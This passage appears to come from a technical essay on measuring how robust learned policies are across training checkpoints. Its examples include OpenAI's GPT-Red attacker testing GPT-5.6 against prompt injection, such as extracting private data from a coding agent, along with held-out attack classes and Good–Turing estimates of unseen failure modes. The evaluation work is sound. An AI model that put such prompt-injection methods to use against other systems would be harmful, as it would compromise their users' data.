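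In the comparison by Wallace and colleagues, the GPT-Red attacker improved steadily, so its success rate probably dipped during training because the defenders got better. Separate evidence that the defenders improved came from attacks kept out of training.

Quick and colleagues added two columns to their table for the wind-turbine controllers, one with accurate sensor readings and one with ordinary noise. These revealed which controllers had lost the ability to work without an adversary. They also added a row for a conventional controller that never learns, which gave them a fixed standard for comparing adversaries. But this controller is designed so that false readings can at worst reduce its power to that of turbines facing the wind. Four of the arms-race adversaries reduced its power nearly that far, so the row reveals little about which of them would do the most damage to a controller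 without this safeguard.

The ranking of the adversaries also depended on their opponents. Self-play produced the strongest adversaries when the researchers tested them on the conventional controller, or on average over the controllers from the same training run. But the arms race's adversary did more damage than the others to the best learned controllers from all three training schedules. An average over a row or column therefore depends on the choice of opponents as well as the strength of the policy or adversary.

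### Failures that no adversary in the table looks for

Suppose all three policies in the first table also fail in 40% of long conversations, but the adversaries only send single messages. This weakness wouldn't change any number in the table. More checkpoints from the same training run probably wouldn't reveal it either, because the adversaries learned from the same kind of exchange. Similarly, a table of KataGo versions playing each other could have shown steady progress while all of them misjudged large rings of stones.

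Comparing checkpoints requires both a fixed test suite, to check whether old failures have returned, and an adversary that adapts to the current checkpoint, to find new ones.

### A fresh adversary with the same budget

To compare two checkpoints fairly, a tester can train a new adversary against each, using the same starting parameters, amount of computation and number of queries to the policy. Otherwise, a lower success rate may only mean that one adversary had less time to learn. The attacks on successive versions of KataGo did not meet these conditions.

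Testers should train several adversaries against each checkpoint, because a single adversary can get stuck on a weak attack. The most successful adversary matters most for safety, but each checkpoint should face the same number of them, since the best of ten will usually look stronger than the best of two even if the checkpoints are equally robust.

The query budget also affects the comparison. In one test by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red tended to query the defender more often than GPT-5.5 did, and it also succeeded more often with the same number of queries. Comparing only the final success rates would not have separated these two advantages.

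Testing with a single attempt budget can also rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose policy A fails on half of the attempts in a tenth of the test cases and never fails in the rest, while policy B fails on 1% of attempts in every case. The table shows the share of cases in which each policy fails at least once.

| Attempts per case | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
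| 100 | 10% | 63% |

Policy B looks five times as safe as policy A when testers make one attempt per case, but six times as dangerous when they make 100. Which result matters depends on how many attempts a real attacker could make, so testers should report the whole curve of attack success against attempts or computation.

Wallace and colleagues recorded such curves for GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 on ten tasks in which the attacker had to extract private data from a coding agent running GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red had not trained on these tasks. Each attacker could choose which task to work on next and apply what it had learned from earlier ones. Over three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easy tasks for the same amount of text processed. GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder tasks, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

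If testing had stopped early, the two attackers would have appeared equally good. Testing with only GPT-5.5 would have produced a flat curve, and the tester might have concluded that little was left to find. A flat curve can therefore mean that the adversary has reached its limit, even if the policy still has many failures.

### Held-out attack classes and human testers

A fresh adversary usually has the same design as the one used in training, so it may miss the same failures. One remedy is to leave a whole class of attack out of training and use it only for testing. If the policy resists that class, it has learned something more general than how to recognise the attacks it trained on. However, engineers can only hold out classes of attack they already know about.

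GPT-Red outperformed the participants in the prompt-injection competition, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it does not consider. Their comparison could not measure this advantage well because GPT-Red used scenarios from the competition and did not have to invent its own.

Giving human testers the same budget for every checkpoint is difficult because they remember what they learned from the last one. If a team finds more failures in a new checkpoint, the policy may have got worse or the team may have become better at testing. Retesting the old checkpoint at the same time would help separate these explanations.

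### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-5.6 used several of these methods. Wallace and colleagues first ran a set of GPT-Red's attacks repeatedly against a defender and measured how often each one succeeded. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and uses software tools.

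On these held-out tests, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% during training and reached 89% on the test where it did best. Ambiguous cases and errors in labels or scoring sometimes make a perfect score impossible, so not all of the remaining cases were real failures. The results also don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because Wallace and colleagues chose the stronger attacks for having worked often. An attack that worked well against another defender may also not be among the strongest against GPT-5.6.

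In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in a copy of the competition's scenarios. It could query the model and revise its attacks. Its success rate fell with each new model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. That rate is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack could be much higher. But the exercise left out the protections that OpenAI's products add around the model, so Wallace and colleagues expect real attackers to succeed less often.

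The same version of GPT-Red attacked every model, so a weaker adversary can't explain the falling success rate. But the comparison favours GPT-5.6, because it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and GPT-Red had never trained against it. A stricter test would train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 before measuring its success rate, since this kind of fine-tuning revived the cyclic attack on KataGo.

Wallace and colleagues also tested direct prompt injection, in which the attack arrives in the conversation itself rather than in a document or web page. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had not been trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors, but such training may not account for the whole improvement because the two models differ in many other ways.

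The table shows how far each test was separate from GPT-5.6's training.

| Test | Source of the attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of the attacks | GPT-Red | The stronger attacks |
| Held-out datasets and agentic coding | Apparently GPT-Red | The tasks and scenarios |
| Repeated injection exercise | GPT-Red | The scenarios |
| Five direct-injection benchmarks | GPT-Red | The individual attacks |
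| TensorTrust, a sixth direct-injection benchmark | An online game | The source of the attacks |
| Attacks saved from the competition | Human participants | The source of the attacks |

The tests that use GPT-Red show that GPT-5.6's resistance extends beyond the exact attacks and tasks in its training. These tests are not independent evidence that it can resist other adversaries, because GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks. TensorTrust and the competition attacks come from other sources, but both are fixed sets. Although GPT-5.6 resisted all the competition attacks, participants wrote them before OpenAI released the model, so they could not adapt the attacks to its responses.

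### What a search that finds nothing supports

If an adversary makes 1,000 attempts against a checkpoint and none succeeds, the 3/n bound puts the failure rate below 0.3%. The bound assumes that the attempts are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and it applies only to that distribution. An adversary that revises each attempt after seeing the last result violates this assumption. Converting the result into an ordinary failure rate would also require importance weights, which can't be calculated for most adversaries because their probability of choosing a given input is unknown.

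Although the adversary was trying to cause failures, we can infer that the ordinary risk is lower than the failure rate it produced only if it finds this checkpoint's failures more easily than random testing does. An adversary that tests a car only on hairpin bends would miss crashes that happen on gentle ones, however many attempts it made.

A failed search shows only that this adversary found no failure with this budget. To judge how informative that is, the tester can run the same search on a policy with a known failure, such as an earlier checkpoint or a copy with a deliberate defect. If the search misses the known failure, finding no failure in the current checkpoint is weak evidence that it has none. GPT-Red's higher success rate against earlier models is a check of this kind, and it makes the rate of below 4% against GPT-5.6 more informative.

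*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that security testing should aim to estimate the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources finds a vulnerability the tester missed. It suggests using the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma ciphers.

### The Good–Turing estimate

When a search does find failures, their variety gives some indication of what it has missed. Suppose a tester sorts n failures into modes, and f₁ is the number of modes that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to an unseen mode is

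f₁/n.

Suppose random testing of one humanoid checkpoint produces 200 falls. Three common modes account for 192 of them, two modes occur twice each, and four occur once each. Dividing the four modes seen only once by the 200 falls gives an estimated 2% chance that the next fall belongs to a new mode. If this checkpoint falls once in 10,000 episodes, the chance that the next episode ends in a new kind of fall is about two in a million.

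To see why this works, let sᵢ be the share of all failures that belong to mode i. The chance that this mode occurs exactly once among n independent failures is n·sᵢ·(1−sᵢ)^(n−1). The average value of f₁/n is therefore

Σ sᵢ·(1−sᵢ)^(n−1), summed over all modes.

This is also the chance that a new failure belongs to a mode absent from n−1 earlier failures, so on average the estimate is exactly right for n−1 failures and very slightly too high for n.

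Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this method to software testing by treating kinds of program behaviour as ecologists treat species. He cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n, so the typical error with 200 failures is at most about 7 percentage points. The error is usually smaller when few modes occur only once, but the estimate of 2% is still rough. If no mode occurred exactly once (f₁ = 0), the estimate would be zero, which no finite sample can justify. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, avoid this by setting f₁ to at least 1, so the estimate for 200 failures is never below 0.5%.

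The result also depends on how the tester defines a mode. Treating every fall as its own mode would give an estimate of 100%, while treating all falls as one mode would give zero. The tester therefore has to use the same definitions for every checkpoint. Unseen modes can matter even when the estimate is small, since further training can turn a rare mode into the main one, as it did with the backward leans in the table of starting poses.

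### Testing without any failures

When a search finds no failures, it has none to sort into modes, so Böhme sorts the program's behaviour instead. He tested an image-reading library with a fuzzer, a program that feeds automatically generated inputs to software. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the library had not crashed, and 447 paths through its code had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would produce new behaviour was therefore about seven in a million. A first crash would count as new behaviour, so its probability could be no higher than the true chance of new behaviour. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to less than one in a million.

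If the inputs had been independent draws from a fixed distribution, the 3/n rule would have given a much smaller upper limit on the crash probability after 12 hours, about 1 in 21 million. Unlike the 3/n rule, the Good–Turing estimate measures how often the tests still reach new behaviour, which helps the tester decide whether to continue. Both calculations cover only inputs that the fuzzer can produce.

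Applying this to a learned policy is harder, because a neural network usually performs the same operations on every input and so has no comparable paths. A tester could group episodes by what happened, such as a car's speed and position on the road, but the estimate would depend on how fine the groups were. The policy's randomness is also a problem, because the method requires the same input always to produce the same behaviour. Böhme suggests treating any random choices as part of the input.

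### Why an adaptive search underestimates what is left

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the probability of each mode stays the same while the tester collects failures. Suppose an adversary produces 10,000 failures that all belong to a few common modes. It then discovers a new region, and its next 100 failures include 20 modes that each occur once. The estimated probability that the next failure belongs to a new mode is 20/10,100, or about 0.2%, but based on the latest 100 failures alone, it may be about 20%. The estimate is so low because it includes the 10,000 earlier failures, which contain no information about the new region.

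Fuzzers that learn from their results cause the same problem. They keep inputs that reached new code and alter them further, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. Böhme's original study found that the resulting bias was fairly small and shrank with more tests. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates of the remaining risk were systematically and substantially too low for such fuzzers. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level might have needed a search orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that level.

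Lee and Böhme compared several corrections on eight programs. One counts only what has occurred once since the fuzzer last added a new input to its collection. Its estimates were typically about 2,600 times too low, perhaps partly because the printed formula still divides by the total number of tests. Another makes a separate estimate for each input in the collection and weights it by how often the fuzzer picks that input. Its estimates were typically about 70 times too high, or 33 times with a further adjustment. Overestimates are safer than underestimates when deciding whether to stop testing.

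The further adjustment addresses an error in the opposite direction, which occurs even when the test distribution is fixed, because a single test can reveal many new things at once. In an illustration by Lee and Böhme, the hundredth run of a program is the first to enter a long branch of its code, and the number of code sections seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such section. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. With a fixed test distribution, this reduced the median error to about a fifth. Similarly, if a car controlled by a driving policy leaves its lane and then hits a barrier in one episode, and neither failure has occurred before, the tester should count one episode rather than two failure modes.

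These corrections assume that the program under test stays the same, so they do not cover a policy that is still training. The tester can avoid the problem by freezing the checkpoint and the adversary, collecting a new set of independent failures and calculating the estimate from those alone. The estimate then applies only to that checkpoint and adversary. For example, if a tester had sorted the ring-capturing adversary's wins against the December 2023 version of KataGo by failure mode, nearly all would have belonged to one mode. The estimated chance of an unseen mode would have been close to zero, although the gift exploit also worked against that version.
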